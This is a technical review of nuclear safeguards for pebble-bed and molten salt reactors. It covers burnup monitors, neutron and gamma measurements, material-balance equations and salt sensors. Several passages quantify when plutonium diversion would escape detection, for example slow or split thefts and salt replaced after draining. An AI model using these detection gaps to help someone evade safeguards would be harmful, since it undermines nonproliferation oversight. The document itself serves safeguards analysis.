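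The monitor can use the caesium-137 peak alone, but the operator then has to know exactly what fraction of the gamma rays reaches the detector. It can also compare caesium-137 with caesium-134, which has a peak at 604 keV. A misaligned detector affects both peaks in much the same way, so most of the error cancels. However, caesium-134 forms when another fission product captures a neutron, and half of it decays in two years, so the ratio depends on where the pebble has been and how quickly it burned. Kovacic and colleagues concluded in 2023 that this dependence made the ratio unsuitable for pebbles unless a model corrected for it, and they preferred caesium-137 alone.

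### Tests on irradiated fuel

In later measurements at Oak Ridge, the caesium ratio indicated burnup more reliably than the caesium-137 peak. The United States had no irradiated pebbles, so Hu, Hartanto and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma and Neutron Measurement and Modeling of Irradiated TRISO Fuel*, tested loose fuel particles and small cylinders of fuel called compacts. The ratio followed burnup well in most samples. The caesium-137 peak varied widely between samples of similar burnup, partly because the researchers could not see where the fuel lay inside its steel containers.

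But the team's calculated ratios were on average about 10 percent higher than the measured ones. If the ratio rises roughly in proportion to burnup, that is an error of 9 gigawatt-days per tonne near the end of a pebble's life, about as much burnup as the pebble gains on its sixth pass. An operator could correct a constant offset with pebbles of known burnup. Measuring every pebble in the same position should also reduce the scatter in the caesium-137 peak, so these tests do not rule out the method that Kovacic and colleagues preferred.

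They also don't show how well either method would work after 100 hours. Many of the samples had cooled for three to twelve years, so the interfering iodine had decayed. *Nondestructive Assay of Irradiated TRISO Fuel* (Stark, 2026) describes a plan by Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to close this gap. The researchers would put old test particles back into a reactor to renew their short-lived fission products, then measure them for four to eight hours. They would use a microcalorimeter, which registers each gamma ray as a tiny temperature rise in a very cold sensor and separates energies more finely than a germanium detector can.

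Better energy resolution could save a lot of fuel. *Gamma Spectroscopy Signatures of Irradiated Solid-Form TRISO Fuel* (2026) estimates that germanium detectors alone allow about four confident passes, for a final burnup of 67.8 gigawatt-days per tonne. Longer microcalorimeter measurements on samples of pebbles might allow three more passes and a burnup of 95.6. This estimate is much less favorable to germanium than the 2 percent precision in the Oak Ridge simulation. If it is right, a plant without microcalorimeters would use about 40 percent more pebbles for the same energy, and inspectors would have to account for all of them.

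### Counting neutrons instead

A well-burnt pebble also contains about a milligram of curium, which forms when plutonium keeps absorbing neutrons. Curium atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons, which a passive counter can detect. It takes several captures to make curium, so the neutron signal rises much faster than burnup. The table gives simulated values for a PBMR pebble, with burnup and neutron figures from McElroy and colleagues and plutonium figures from Kovacic and colleagues.

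| Passes completed | Burnup (gigawatt-days per tonne) | Neutron counts per second | Plutonium-239 (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 4 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 35 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 136 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 67.8 | 322 | 53.4 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 603 | 53.4 |
| 6 | 88.6 | 986 | 53.6 |
| 7 | 93.8 | 1,254 | 54.4 |

Between the fifth and sixth passes, burnup rises by 11 percent and the neutron count by 63 percent. Neutron counting should therefore make it easier to tell these pebbles apart, but the simulation assumes almost no background radiation.

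The Oak Ridge researchers tested a small neutron counter by pushing it through the wall of a hot cell to measure fuel compacts. Spent fuel rods in the same cell produced about 2,200 counts a second, while a compact was expected to produce about 30, and McElroy and colleagues report that they could not obtain reliable data. Hu and colleagues, who describe the hot-cell work in more detail, did get readings from two samples after reducing the background. One gave 2.3 counts a second where their model predicted 14.9, and the other gave 3.1 where it predicted 0.006. The counter was probably working properly, since its readings from a standard californium source agreed with the model to within 4 percent. A whole pebble would be a much stronger source than these samples, but the background beside a running reactor could also be much higher.

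Active interrogation fires neutrons at the pebble instead of relying on those the pebble emits on its own. McElroy and colleagues simulated a version called differential die-away, in which a generator sends out a short burst of fast neutrons. These soon slow down, and a layer of cadmium then keeps them out of the detectors. For several hundred microseconds, however, the slow neutrons continue to split uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the pebble, which releases new fast neutrons, so most of what the detectors register in that period comes from fissile material.

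Commercial systems of this kind can detect less than 10 mg of fissile material in two minutes, and a spent pebble contains about 200 mg. But McElroy and colleagues report only simulated results for pebbles, from a chamber they had not optimised. They also say that further work is needed to establish whether an automated system would be practical in a pebble-bed plant.

### From burnup to plutonium

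Gamma spectrometry measures fission products and passive neutron counting mostly measures curium, so inspectors need a reactor code to estimate the plutonium from either. Active interrogation responds to both plutonium and uranium-235. In the model by Kovacic and colleagues, an average retired pebble contains 142 mg of uranium-235 and 124 mg of plutonium, but only about 72 mg of the plutonium is in isotopes that slow neutrons readily split. Inspectors would still need a code to separate the signal of those isotopes from that of the uranium and to estimate the other 52 mg.

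A more direct method uses the pebble's own gamma rays, which make uranium and plutonium atoms emit X-rays of characteristic energies. The ratio of the two sets of X-rays gives the ratio of the two elements. McElroy and colleagues report that this has worked on irradiated TRISO fuel after about three years of cooling, but the measurement took a long time and they saw no obvious way to make it practical.

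The codes therefore matter a great deal. Kovacic and colleagues simulated 20,000 pebble histories with varied routes, speeds and power levels. Plutonium-239 levels off after about three passes, because by then the pebble burns plutonium-239 almost as fast as it produces it. Total plutonium at retirement varied by about 6.5 mg from pebble to pebble, but they estimated that a canister of 2,000 spent pebbles would hold 248.4 g of plutonium, with an uncertainty of only 0.29 g.

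That uncertainty covers only random differences between pebbles (6.5 mg × √2,000 is 0.29 g), not systematic error in the code. The team calculated 125.9 mg of plutonium per pebble after six passes, while an earlier calculation they used for comparison gave 137.8 mg. Over 2,000 pebbles, the difference is about 24 g, more than 80 times the stated uncertainty.

Rounding can also introduce errors into the accounting records. US plants report enriched uranium and plutonium to a national database in whole grams. A fresh pebble contains 0.864 g of uranium-235, which rounds up to 1 g. If the operator rounded each pebble separately, the records for a core of 452,000 fresh pebbles would include 61.5 kg of uranium-235 that did not exist, most of a significant quantity. The plutonium in a spent pebble would round to zero, so the records would show no plutonium in a full canister. Kovacic and colleagues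 recommend rounding the total for each container instead, which reduces the uranium discrepancy to about 0.3 kg and the plutonium discrepancy to less than a gram.

Inspectors would also want to check full canisters independently of the operator's monitor. In *Identifying Technical Challenges in Safeguards Measurements of Advanced Small Modular Reactor Fuel*, Hu, Hartanto and McElroy (2024) simulated the fork detector, which the IAEA has long used to measure neutrons and gamma rays from spent light-water assemblies. The detector registered far fewer neutrons from pebble canisters than from those assemblies and was worse at detecting missing fuel. The canisters will probably stand in air instead of water, so radiation from neighbouring canisters would interfere more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Identify and Assess Technical Challenges in Safeguards Measurements* concludes that existing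 Cerenkov viewers would probably not work in air, because the glow is weaker there.

### When should a pebble retire?

Every burnup monitor will sometimes retire a pebble too early or return one to the core that should have been retired. Kovacic and colleagues estimated how often these errors would occur with a burnup limit of 100 gigawatt-days per tonne. In their model, one more pass through the core could add up to 16.8 gigawatt-days per tonne, so a pebble should be retired once its true burnup reaches 83.2. They assumed a measurement error of 2.5 percent, since nobody yet knew the actual figure, and tried several settings for the monitor.

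| Monitor retires pebbles at | Average burnup at retirement | False retirements | False recirculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0 | 90.2 | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 83.2 | 88.7 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 81.2 | 87.2 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 79.3 | 85.5 | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 72.4 | 78.4 | 18.9% | almost none |

The false retirement rate is the share of checks on pebbles with burnup below 83.2 that wrongly retire the pebble. The false recirculation rate is the share of checks on pebbles above 83.2 that wrongly send the pebble back through the reactor. To reach the PBMR's average burnup of about 90, the operator would have to use the top setting and recirculate about one in seven of the pebbles checked above 83.2. Most of these would stay under 100, because few pebbles take the hottest route.

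These errors hardly matter to a regulator concerned with theft, because a thief has to take whole pebbles and the operator can count them. For the IAEA, a cautious setting would make early retirement routine, which would make it somewhat easier for a state to hide the removal of fuel that was not fully burnt. It would not help hide a pebble removed after a single pass, because the pebble's burnup would be around 20, low enough for a monitor with an error of 2.5 percent to distinguish it easily from spent fuel.

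### Finding a pebble that does not belong

Burnup readings might also help inspectors spot undeclared target pebbles. Suppose two pebbles contain the same amount of caesium-137, but one started with less uranium-235. That pebble had to absorb more neutrons to produce the same number of fissions, so it should contain more caesium-134 and curium. Its caesium ratio and neutron count would then both be higher than the reactor code predicts for a declared pebble. Hu and colleagues consider neutron measurements particularly useful here because two pebbles with similar gamma spectra may contain different amounts of fissile material.

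A single odd reading would prove little. Ordinary pebbles take different routes and so have different ratios, and the codes may be wrong by 10 percent. New reactors also start up with fuel of lower enrichment, which could make innocent readings look suspicious. But a state would need many thousands of targets, and inspectors could look for their effect on the readings as a whole. Kovacic and colleagues suggest a statistical test of whether the measured and predicted caesium-137 values come from the same distribution. They intended it as a check on the reactor code, but inspectors could also use it to look for targets, provided the IAEA had its own monitor or could be sure the state had not altered the operator's data.

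### Pebbles left behind in Germany

The longest published operating record comes from the AVR, a 15-megawatt experimental reactor at Jülich that ran from 1967 to 1988 with about 100,000 pebbles in its core. The plant measured pebbles individually as they circulated and discharged those with the highest burnup. *Status of the AVR Decommissioning Project* (Wahlen, Wahl and Pohl, 2000) reports that the early burnup device was too imprecise and that many pebbles stayed in circulation when they should have been discharged. In some of the early fuel, up to 20 percent of the heavy atoms had split, roughly twice the burnup planned for the PBMR.

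Emptying the core took four years instead of the planned 19 months. The operators then drilled through the side of the reactor, put in a camera, and found pebbles in the cooling slits of the sloping floor, which they had expected to be clear. Cracks and shifting blocks had widened the slits enough for pebbles to sink into them. The operators counted 77 pebbles and freed 33. The rest lay too deep for their tool, and the pictures suggested more underneath. They put the upper limit at 197 pebbles, or the equivalent in broken pieces, containing 98 g of fissile material.

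Wahlen and colleagues did not consider this a safeguards problem, and the amount is small by the IAEA's measure. But it weakens the idea of clearing a core to get a reliable recount. If the same 0.2 percent of pebbles stayed behind in a PBMR, the count would miss about 900 pebbles containing up to 110 g of plutonium.

A dispute later arose in Germany over whether the AVR's records accounted for all its pebbles. The official figures are too coarse to settle it. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Räumungsoptionen des Atommülls aus Jülich und Sicherheit des Zwischenlagers Ahaus* (2025), a government reply to members of parliament, repeats a total of about 300,000 fuel pebbles in 152 casks. If that total is correct to the nearest ten thousand, it could still be off by 5,000. Most AVR pebbles contained 1 g of uranium-235 when fresh, so 5,000 of them would have held at most 5 kg, a fifth of a significant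 quantity of high-enriched uranium. Counting the balls in the casks would not be enough to settle the dispute, because the casks also contain balls without fuel.

The contents of the casks are known largely from calculation. *Transport cask nuclide inventory calculations for spent pebble-bed reactor fuel*, by Žerovnik, Ruprecht and Kesting, describes how Germany's nuclear waste regulator, BASE, checked the licence holder's figures for transport safety by running its own computer models and comparing predictions with gamma measurements for one pebble. BASE approved the transport of all 152 casks in August 2025, but its staff found that the uncertainties were much larger than for light-water fuel. A change of a few hundred degrees in core temperature could alter the amounts of heavier elements such as curium by up to 10 percent.

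An error that large in the assumed temperature is quite possible. Moormann reports in *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* that parts of the core were more than 200 degrees hotter than calculated. The operators discovered this only a year before the final shutdown, because they could not put instruments among the moving pebbles. A code that assumed the calculated temperatures would have given a wrong inventory, and there would have been no direct measurement of plutonium at the core outlet to correct it.

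Germany's larger pebble-bed reactor, the 300-megawatt THTR-300, was to rely on automatic counters. *Safeguards-system for pebble bed reactors*, a paper from the Jülich research centre, describes a layout in which every fuel pebble had to pass one counter entering the reactor and another leaving it. Walls and surveillance would rule out other routes, so the IAEA could follow the inventory continuously with fewer inspections. This is essentially the number balance later proposed for the PBMR. Because the paper describes a planned system, it doesn't show whether the counters worked.

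### China's working reactors

When Hu and colleagues wrote in 2025, all three operating pebble-bed reactors were in China. The HTR-10, the test reactor whose duplicate pebble counters did not quite agree, has run since 2000 and uses a germanium detector to measure burnup. The other two reactors make up the HTR-PM, a demonstration plant in Shandong province that entered commercial operation in December 2023. According to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*, each reactor has more than 400,000 pebbles, and the two drive a single 210-megawatt turbine.

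China has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA does not inspect all its civilian plants. Under a voluntary agreement, China offers a list of facilities and the agency chooses which ones to safeguard. The IAEA selected the HTR-PM in September 2017, before the plant was finished. Because the agency selects each plant separately, it may or may not also inspect the HTR-10.

*High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor with Pebble Fuel*, by Miao of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, set out an accounting approach for the HTR-PM before the reactor started up. The approach treats pebbles as bulk material during delivery and storage and as items inside the reactor. Kovacic and colleagues do roughly the reverse for US plants, but the accounts in both schemes are based on the number of pebbles.

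Miao considered broken pebbles and counter faults extremely unlikely but still expected them to cause a discrepancy in the accounts eventually, and wanted agreed criteria for judging the MUF. The plain graphite balls might not appear in the nuclear material records, so fuel pebbles could leave with them if the radiation monitor that separates the two failed. Large pebble-bed reactors are now running under these conditions, but the design of an accounting system cannot show how often the counters give different totals or how large the MUF becomes. Those figures would be better evidence than another simulation of whether the number balance works.

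### The American projects

The two leading US projects will need the same kind of monitor. X-energy's Xe-100, a helium-cooled reactor, holds about 220,000 pebbles, roughly half as many as the PBMR. The US Department of Energy chose the Xe-100 for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program in October 2020, and Oak Ridge and Sandia national laboratories are helping the company with domestic safeguards. Hermes is a small test reactor for Kairos Power's salt-cooled design, and the department supports it under a programme to reduce the risks of later demonstration plants.

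Neither project had provided irradiated pebbles for the Oak Ridge tests that Hu and colleagues reported in August 2025. The experiments that Stark outlined in April 2026 still used particles from older fuel tests. Kovacic and colleagues recommend that the first US plants send a sample of their spent pebbles for laboratory analysis, including chemical analysis that destroys the pebble. The analysis would measure how much plutonium the pebbles contain, and operators could use the results to calibrate the burnup monitor and check the reactor code.

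## Why does a material balance fail inside a molten salt reactor?

A spent pebble's plutonium content hardly changes after the pebble leaves the core, so inspectors can keep using the figure a laboratory gets by dissolving it. In a liquid-fuel molten salt reactor, the operator pumps hot liquid fuel around a loop for years, and the amount of plutonium in it changes every day, so inspectors can't keep relying on a single measurement in the same way.

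### Fuel that changes as it flows

The fuel is a uranium salt, usually a fluoride or chloride, dissolved in a carrier salt such as lithium fluoride or sodium chloride. Oak Ridge ran a small reactor of this kind in the 1960s. Its engineers later drew up a larger concept, the Molten Salt Demonstration Reactor (MSDR), which would produce 750 megawatts of heat and 350 megawatts of electricity. Safeguards researchers now use the MSDR as a test case.

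Several processes change the salt at once. As in solid fuel, uranium-235 burns away and plutonium builds up. The operator keeps adding enriched uranium to sustain the reaction. Krypton and xenon leave the salt as gases, which the plant draws off. Other fission products stay in the salt or leave it, depending on their chemistry. *Flow Enhanced Electrochemical Sensor Performance in Complex Salt Systems* (Doniger, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists strontium, zirconium and cerium among those that stay dissolved, whereas metals such as molybdenum, ruthenium and palladium may leave with the gas or plate out on the vessel walls. Some uranium and plutonium can also settle in pumps, filters and heat exchangers.

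Accounting is simpler at an enrichment plant, even though its uranium is a gas and cannot be counted item by item either. The plant only sorts atoms, so all the uranium-235 that goes in comes out in the product or the depleted uranium, or stays in the equipment. Pressing uranium powder into pellets at a fuel factory doesn't change the amount of uranium-235 either. At both facilities, the operator can calculate how much should be present by subtracting shipments from deliveries.

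That method gives no figure for plutonium in a reactor that starts on fresh uranium, because nobody delivers any. The book inventory has to come from a computer code that estimates how much plutonium the reactor has produced and burned. At a light-water reactor, inspectors can verify the numbered fuel assemblies instead, but in a salt loop they have only the calculated figure to check. Shoman and Higgins (2023), in *Material Accountancy for Molten Salt Reactors*, point out that without the calculation nobody could tell a theft from the normal effects of running the reactor.

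When a predicted quantity and a measured one disagree, it may be hard to tell why, since the cause may be accumulated error or diversion (Hogue, 2025, Oak Ridge). There is also little operating data to test the prediction codes against. Parada, Kovacic and DeGuire (2026), in *Material Control and Accounting for molten salt fuel synthesis*, list the lack of benchmarked codes for this type of fuel as one of the main accounting problems at the reactor.

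### Looking for 8 kg in 1,200 kg

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories tested a balance of this kind on a simulated MSDR (Higgins, Shoman and Cipiti, 2021, *Limitations of Overall Measurement Error for Molten Salt Reactors*). In the simulation, the same salt stays in the reactor for eight years, and its plutonium increases throughout, reaching more than 1,200 kg by the end. The reactor adds an average of about 0.4 kg a day, or one significant quantity every 19 days.

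The simulated inspectors compare the measured change in plutonium since the last balance with the calculated change:

MUF = (I_m,t − I_m,t−1) − (I_c,t − I_c,t−1)

Here I is the plutonium inventory, m marks a measured value, c marks a calculated one, and t and t−1 are the dates of the two balances. Each inventory is the mass of the salt multiplied by its plutonium concentration. Higgins and colleagues assumed the following errors because no operating reactor could supply real ones.

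| Quantity | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of salt | 1% | 1% |
| Measured plutonium concentration | 1% | 1% |
| Calculated plutonium concentration | 1% | 4% |

The 4 percent comes from uncertainty in the nuclear data the code uses, such as the chance that a given atom will absorb a neutron.

At the end of the salt's life, one significant quantity, 8 kg, is 0.67 percent of the 1,200 kg inventory. An error of 1 percent in the inventory is 12 kg, more than the amount inspectors are looking for. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, sigma MUF must be no more than about 2.4 kg, or 0.2 percent of the inventory. This limit applies to all sources of error combined, so if four equal and independent errors contribute, each can be at most 0.1 percent.

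Higgins and colleagues simulated the theft of 8 kg early, midway and late in the eight years, each at three speeds. The average MUF rose above two sigma for the early theft, a little over a year after start-up, but stayed well within two sigma for the later ones. Their work belongs to a US programme on theft from licensed plants, but they used the IAEA's significant quantity, so the result also bears on diversion by a state.

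A rough calculation gives much the same pattern. Suppose plutonium builds up evenly at 150 kg a year. An error in the salt's mass cancels out because it affects the measured and calculated inventories alike. Most of the systematic error also cancels between one balance and the next. That leaves four random errors of 1 percent, one for each term in the equation, which combine to 2 percent of the inventory.

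| Time since start-up | Plutonium in the salt | Sigma MUF | Size of an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 150 kg | 3 kg | 2.7 sigma |
| 4 years | 600 kg | 12 kg | 0.7 sigma |
| 8 years | 1,200 kg | 24 kg | 0.3 sigma |

Even the early result is less reassuring than it looks, because the two-sigma figure is an average over many simulated runs, and a real plant gets only one. If a loss raises the average MUF to just over two sigma, an alarm set at two sigma will miss it nearly half the time. When Higgins and colleagues plotted individual runs, measurement error made the MUF fluctuate so much that they concluded it was a poor indicator of loss on its own.

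The equation also misses a theft in which someone drains off salt and puts nothing back. The concentration stays the same, and the smaller mass lowers both inventories equally, so the MUF stays at zero. Inspectors would have to notice the drop in the salt level, which for a theft of 8 kg is about 5 percent after one year but only 0.67 percent after eight years. Shoman and Higgins expected level gauges and similar instruments to detect such a drop, so in their later simulations the thief replaces the stolen salt with an equal mass of something else.

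### Why repeating the measurement helps only so much

At the end of the salt's life, averaging 25 independent readings would cut a random error of 12 kg to 12/√25, or 2.4 kg. A sensor that takes a reading every few minutes could collect them in an afternoon.

Averaging does not reduce systematic error, so a sensor with a 1 percent calibration error would still be off by 12 kg. The 4 percent error in the calculation amounts to 48 kg, or six significant quantities, and rerunning the code with the same nuclear data will reproduce it.

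The Sandia equation avoids much of this problem by comparing changes instead of totals. Shoman and Higgins tested it against a simpler formula, measured inventory minus calculated inventory, and found that the Sandia equation had a much lower variance. With the errors in the table above, the simpler formula gives a sigma of about 52 kg after eight years, compared with 24 kg for the Sandia equation. If the balances are a month apart, the plutonium grows by only 12.5 kg between them, and 4 percent of that is 0.5 kg.

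But the error comes back if a state takes a little plutonium every month, because inspectors then have to add up the monthly results to see the loss. The intermediate inventories cancel in the sum, leaving the total measured growth minus the total calculated growth. Over eight years the calculated growth is 1,200 kg, and a 4 percent error in it is 48 kg again. The systematic error also has to stay the same to cancel. If the operator recalibrates or replaces a sensor between two balances, the change in its bias will look like plutonium appearing or disappearing.

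### Other reactors, other errors

Shoman and Higgins then simulated five designs with a more sensitive statistical test, which checks for a trend across successive balances. They tuned it to give a false alarm about 5 percent of the time in a normal year. For the MSDR, they varied the measurement error and the date on which a thief took 8 kg of plutonium all at once. The table gives the chance of detecting the loss.

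| Theft begins after | 0.1% error | 0.5% error | 1% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 72% | 16% | 5% |
| 3 years | 100% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| 7 years | 67% | 8% | 6% | 6% |

A 5 or 6 percent chance of detection is no better than the test's false alarm rate. At 1 percent error, even the early theft usually goes undetected, a worse result than the 2021 study suggested. Spreading the theft of plutonium over two balance periods makes it harder to detect. With 0.1 percent error, this lowers the chance of catching the latest theft from 67 to 15 percent.

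The other four designs are larger, and all are fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down and usually need more fissile material. For each, Shoman and Higgins estimated sigma MUF with 1 percent measurement errors and multiplied it by 3.28 to get the smallest loss that inspectors could detect 95 percent of the time.

| Design | Heat output (megawatts) | Material | Average sigma MUF | Smallest detectable loss |
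|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDR | 750 | Plutonium | 26 kg | 86 kg |
| MOSART | 2,400 | Uranium-233 | 34 kg | 110 kg |
| MOSART | 2,400 | Plutonium | 141 kg | 463 kg |
| MSFR | 3,000 | Uranium-233 | 63 kg | 207 kg |
| REBUS | 3,700 | Plutonium | 242 kg | 794 kg |
| MCSFR | 6,000 | Plutonium | 88 kg | 289 kg |

For REBUS, the smallest detectable loss is about 99 significant quantities. The average of 26 kg for the MSDR is roughly twice what the rough calculation above gives, so that calculation made the inspectors' task look easier than it is. Factors other than size also matter. The MCSFR, a British concept from the 1970s, has the highest output of the five but a much lower sigma than REBUS or MOSART's plutonium. Shoman and Higgins suggest that designers could aim for a low fissile inventory.

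Some designs surround the fuel salt with a second salt, called a blanket, to breed new fissile material. In the MSFR, the blanket produces protactinium-233, which decays into uranium-233. Shoman and Higgins simulated the removal of nearly all the protactinium, about 4 kg. Because they treated both salts as a single material balance area, the much larger inventory in the fuel masked the loss. With errors of 0.1 percent, the test detected the loss only 6 to 14 percent of the time. A separate balance for the blanket should detect it far more often, since a 1 percent error on 4 kg is only 40 g.

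These figures are probably optimistic. To estimate the error in the calculation, Shoman and Higgins ran their code 500 times for each type of reactor with slightly different nuclear data. The results varied by about 4 percent for the MSDR and 0.25 percent for the fast reactors. They call these lower limits because the method leaves out errors from unexpected chemistry, plating and holdup, and from imperfect knowledge of core conditions.

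Oak Ridge reached a similar answer by a different method in Chirayath, DeGuire and colleagues (2025), *Control Boundary Analysis for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors*, which addresses theft under US rules, not international safeguards. The team modelled two fluoride reactors, of 2,250 and 750 megawatts, and two chloride fast reactors, of 1,200 and 180 megawatts. They simulated each at steady full power, with a more realistic power history, and with a highly variable one. They treated the simulated inventory as the true value and drew random values around it to represent what the operator might calculate or measure.

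Chirayath and colleagues first assumed an error of 8 percent for the calculation and 5 percent for the measurement, based on experience with light-water fuel. Even when they reduced both to 1 percent, discrepancies of kilograms remained possible, and these grew as plutonium built up. The conclusion was the same for all four reactors under all three power histories. For the first plants, they recommend controlling what crosses the boundary of the reactor system instead of relying on an inventory of the salt.

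They add that inventories might become useful if both errors fell below 1 percent. For the IAEA's purposes, that would be enough only in a reactor with little plutonium. Two independent errors of 1 percent combine to 1.4 percent, which exceeds 2.4 kg once the inventory is above about 170 kg. At 150 kg a year, the MSDR would reach that inventory in its second year. The Oak Ridge method also draws a new error around the true value at each step, so it does not include a persistent bias in the code or the instrument.

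### Measuring the salt

Operators can measure the salt where it flows, route some of it to an instrument, or remove a sample for analysis. *On-line, In-line, and At-line Monitoring of Molten Salt Systems* (Hoyt, Polke and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. A sensor in the loop gives immediate results and opens no route for removing fuel, but it has to survive in hot, corrosive, radioactive salt and measures the salt at only one point. Moving samples to a station beside the loop lets the operator use ordinary instruments but creates a possible diversion path. Laboratory analysis, the traditional method, is slow, destroys the sample, and often requires a large amount of highly radioactive material. A sample represents the whole inventory only if the salt is well mixed, which Higgins and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

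The most developed sensor technique is voltammetry. The instrument applies a changing voltage to electrodes in the salt and records the current. The current peaks at the voltage where dissolved uranium ions each give up an electron, and the height of the peak indicates the uranium concentration. At high concentrations, the currents are so large that the salt's resistance distorts the peak. Argonne National Laboratory has spent several years working out corrections. Doniger, Penley and colleagues (2026) summarise the progress by US fiscal year in *Hybrid MC&A Tools for MSRs*.

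| Year | Uranium chloride in the salt, by weight | Error in uranium concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 1–5% | 2.6% in total |
| 2024 | 55–72% | 4.0% in total |
| 2025 | 55–72%, with stand-ins for fission products | 1.3% in total |
| 2026 | 76%, with added cerium chloride | 1% random, total still to be confirmed |

For the 2025 tests, researchers added up to nine non-radioactive elements to salt that was about half uranium by weight. Each element made up about 1 percent of the mixture, which for three of them represented about 30 years of reactor operation. The uranium peak kept its shape and position. The 2025 report gives a systematic error of 0.8 percent and a random error of 1.3 percent. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 1.5 percent, slightly more than the total in the summary. A second type of sensor, built for moving salt, had a random error of about 1.3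 percent in salt with 43 percent uranium chloride.

These are good results for an instrument in molten salt, but they are for uranium, and the MSDR balance requires plutonium measurements. That reactor holds about 121 tonnes of heavy metal, so plutonium is only around 1 percent of the total even at the end. A 1 percent error in the uranium would be about as large as the entire plutonium inventory. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the plutonium directly, from its much smaller peak. The MSDR also uses fluoride salt, while the tests in the table were all in chlorides.

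Argonne's sensors have also worked for years in salt containing real dissolved spent fuel, at a plant that recovers uranium by passing a current through the salt. Hoyt and colleagues show plutonium, uranium and rare-earth peaks from such salt, but give no error for uranium or plutonium there. They also describe problems that arise outside the laboratory. Metals corroded from the equipment add peaks, and long cables weaken the signal in ways that existing corrections do not fully compensate for. Converting a peak into a concentration also requires knowing how fast the ions move through the salt, and published values for some ions differ widely.

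Optical methods might detect elements that voltammetry struggles with, such as americium and curium. In Raman spectroscopy, a laser shines on the salt, and the shift in the colour of the scattered light reveals which chemical bonds are present. Argonne has used it through a sapphire window to detect cerium in molten uranium salt at 550 °C, but has not yet used it to measure how much was there. Another method fires laser pulses that turn a speck of the salt into glowing plasma, whose colours identify the elements. It measured cerium in solid salt at room temperature with a random error of 7.4 percent. Uranium makes this harder because it emits light at so many wavelengths that it obscures the light from other elements.

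To calculate an inventory from a concentration, inspectors also need the mass of the salt. They can multiply its volume by its density, but Gardner (2025), in *Measurement Uncertainty and the Effect of Impurites on Molten Salt Properties*, gives uncertainties of up to 2 percent for density measurements on salt with stand-in fission products. For an inventory of 1,200 kg of plutonium, that uncertainty alone could amount to 24 kg. The error would cancel in the Sandia equation, which uses the same salt mass on both sides, but it would affect any figure for how much plutonium the reactor contains. Inspectors can also determine the mass by mixing in a known amount of a radioactive tracer and measuring its dilution. *Gamma-ray spectra analyses of molten salts in spent nuclear fuels pyroprocessing facilities* examines the uncertainty of this method using europium-154 in real salt from Idaho National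 Laboratory.

Instruments are not ready even for fresh salt, which should be easier to measure because it has not yet been in the reactor. *Survey of prospective techniques for molten salt reactor feed monitoring*, written with IAEA safeguards in mind, reviews 18 ways to measure the uranium and uranium-235 in the feed. It concludes that none, alone or in combination, is mature enough to use at a plant, and that most have hardly any experimental data from molten salt.

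The same shortage affects sensors for the reactor itself. Argonne's flow sensors ran for more than 900 hours in a test loop at Kairos Power, and another of its sensors worked in a 476-hour test at TerraPower, a US company developing a chloride-fuelled fast reactor. Neither loop contained uranium. *Actinide Salt Loop and Sensor Development at Argonne* (Shaheen and Hoyt, 2025) describes a pumped loop containing uranium and similar elements, with hot and cooler sections, as the ideal stand-in for a working reactor. Argonne was building and installing such loops in 2025 (Shaheen, Polke and colleagues, 2025, *Design, Construction, and Installation of In-Glovebox Pumped Actinide Molten Salt Loops*).

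Researchers are aiming for better accuracy, but not yet for the accuracy that a full balance would need. *Development of a Thin-Layer Electrochemical Sensor for Molten Salt Reactors* (Rappleye and Hawthorne, 2023) targets an error below 1 percent, but a full balance would require 0.2 percent for 1,200 kg of plutonium. Doniger and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that errors in a working reactor could be up to twice those in the laboratory, and that nobody can assess them fully until the sensors are installed in one. They say it is "unclear" whether the sensors can be used for material accounting, because the salt holds so much fissile material that even a small percentage error could exceed the limits in US rules.

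## Can control of the boundary replace measurement of the salt?

Inspectors do not measure the plutonium in a light-water core while the reactor runs. They know what went in at the last refuelling, and a seal on the lid shows that nobody has opened it since. Researchers at Oak Ridge have proposed treating a molten salt reactor in much the same way, by watching the openings around the salt loop instead of relying on measurements of the salt. The comparison is imperfect because a salt loop has pipes running in and out while the reactor is at power, whereas a light-water vessel has only one lid that matters and holds nothing small enough to carry off.

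### The closed box and the monitored process

*Safeguards Material Control and Accountancy Considerations for Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue and Dion, 2021) describes two general approaches. In a "black box" balance, the operator or inspector measures the fuel that enters the reactor and the fuel and waste that leave it, and relies on walls, seals and cameras for everything in between. In process monitoring, instruments track the nuclear material throughout the plant, including the salt in the loop.

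The closed box is closer to what inspectors already do, and existing instruments could probably make most of the measurements. Fresh salt arrives as a solid, in containers that can be counted and weighed, and it is usually only weakly radioactive. The quantities are also manageable. A 750-megawatt reactor such as the MSDR splits about 290 kg of heavy atoms in a year at full power, so its yearly feed might contain around 300 kg of uranium-235. A 1 percent error in that is 3 kg, well below the standard deviation of about 23 kg that inspectors can tolerate when looking for a loss of 75 kg.

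Diverted plutonium is easier to detect at the boundary than inside the loop. Near the end of the MSDR's eight-year run, its plutonium is so dilute that 8 kg comes with roughly 800 kg of uranium. A loss of 8 kg would be hidden by the measurement error inside the loop. But to remove it, a diverter would have to move all that intensely radioactive metal, and the salt it is dissolved in, through an opening where detectors should normally register little or nothing. Kovacic, Worrall and colleagues likewise point out in *Safeguards Challenges for Molten Salt Reactors* that a low concentration of fissile material forces a diverter to take a large volume of salt.

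The weakness of the closed box is that its contents may go unmeasured for years. Hogue and Dion expect commercial operators to drain the salt completely only once every few years, because the plant has to stop for it. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a loss of plutonium from irradiated fuel within three months. When the salt does come out, inspectors still have to compare it with a calculated figure, and the errors are no smaller. But they face that problem only once per batch of salt. After measuring it, the operator can seal it in canisters and count those.

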